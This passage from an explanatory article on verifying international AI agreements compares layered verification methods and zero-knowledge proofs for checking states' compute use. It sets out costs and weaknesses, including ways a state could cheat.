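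Frequent checks also mean frequent false alarms. If an innocent fault spoiled one check in 100,000, then 11,000 checks a day would produce a false alarm about every nine days. The third party's machines in the sealed room can help show whose equipment is at fault, but not whether a wrong entry in A's log was a mistake or a lie.

The states could agree to let human experts examine the disputed record inside the room after a set number of failures. Cankaya leaves the details of such investigations to negotiators. B can recheck old records with better software for as long as A keeps them, which should help deter cheating. But deterrence also requires B to find a violation while it can still respond.

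### Data centres nobody declared

One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the states would still need a trusted way to track chips, because a government and its companies could secretly build a data centre. Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem, but said that the proposal didn't cover it and that the solutions seemed more political than technical.

The objection is serious because a better gateway gives A more reason to do its forbidden work elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes several ways governments could lose track of chips. Smugglers leave few records, states may stockpile chips before an agreement, and armies may refuse to let inspectors into sensitive sites that hold AI chips. Most computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier for now.

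Hidden sites also become more useful over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a hidden site could do after two years what would have taken nine times as many chips at the start.

### Covering one weakness with another kind of evidence

The states can also need less trust in any one device by collecting other evidence. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six largely independent layers of verification:

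| Layer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Closest view of what the chips do | Depends on suppliers the inspector may not trust |
| Taps on the network | Can work with existing chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Outside sensors, such as power meters | Can work with existing chips | Probably needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
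| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie without detection |
| Intelligence agencies | A state may need nobody's permission | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The gateway is a version of the second layer. It also builds on a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in which Harack and colleagues proposed a "digital perimeter" that records a whole cluster's traffic.

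With several layers, each can be fairly weak. In the earlier example, B needed a better than one-in-five chance of detecting a secret training run. Two independent layers with an 11% chance each would be enough, since together they would catch A 21% of the time. The last three layers also cover undeclared sites, which gateways can't monitor. For example, an engineer at a secret data centre might talk, or a spy might notice the deliveries.

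The layers are not completely independent, though. If A expels B's inspectors, B may lose the taps, the sensors and the interviews on the same day, as New START inspections stopped all at once. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until research advances substantially. They think the layers that rely on people could, with little preparation, give some assurance, although nobody knows how much.

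*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and put cameras on them. They could also limit the cables so that, for example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else, enough for sending text but too slow for joining a large training run. The inspectors wouldn't have to see any of A's code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. This approach helps with training, where the gateway design is weakest.

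If the states trusted none of these methods, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. Barnett treats this as a last resort because everyone would lose the benefits of the AI models already in use.

### Mathematical proofs instead of a sealed room

Cankaya's backup plan would not need the sealed room. A would publish a hash of its model and later produce a zero-knowledge proof that this model gave a certain answer to a certain request. The proof would reveal neither the model nor the request. B's hardware would never handle A's data, and B would need to trust only the mathematics and its own computer.

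Unlike the zero-knowledge tests for warheads, many of these proofs are files that anyone, including state C, can check later.

To make a proof, A's computer rewrites the entire calculation as equations between whole numbers. It then has to answer random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any equation were false. This resembles the random-column test for matrix multiplication, with added steps that keep the numbers secret.

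Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but making one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, compared existing systems and ran several themselves:

| Task | Reported or measured cost of the proof |
|---|---|
| Running 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters | About 13 minutes on one Nvidia A100 chip |
| One layer of a model with 7 billion parameters | 249 to 341 times as long as the calculation itself |
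| One step of adjusting a model with 7 billion parameters | 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself |

Progress may be quick. One company reports it can prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single H100.

Even the slower systems might be good enough for random checks. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion parameters. If all the proofs succeeded, B could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet, if the computation per proof keeps growing as slowly with model size as it has for small models.

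Rounding causes trouble here as well, because the proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic and so describe a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. Even if A is honest, its proof might not quite match the answer it sent. A valid proof can also mislead. Xia and colleagues point out that someone could fill a large model with numbers that make it behave like a much smaller one, and the proof would still pass. A could then claim that the large model had kept its chips busy, when it had really run the small one and used the spare time for something else.

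Proving an entire training run in the usual way would be impractical, since Baker and colleagues report an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026) propose hashing the intermediate results during training and proving only the steps that B picks at random. They would also redesign the proofs to follow the chips' own rounding. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, not counting the proofs, and that a working demonstration would take about three years. Most of the added cost comes from making the calculations repeatable, which slowed a test on eight chips by 1.6–8.2%.

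These are mostly estimates for a system nobody has built, and the proposal lists 13 unsolved problems. It covers only the first and largest stage of training, at one site, for models that use all their parameters for every token. Many leading models use only some of their parameters for each token and are later trained by trial and error.

The proposal still needs a tap on the cables between A's machines. Without an outside record of the traffic, A could invent a complete and consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place, and prove every step while the chips did something else. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the inspector eventually own and install the tap, so A would again have to control what B's hardware could send out of the building.
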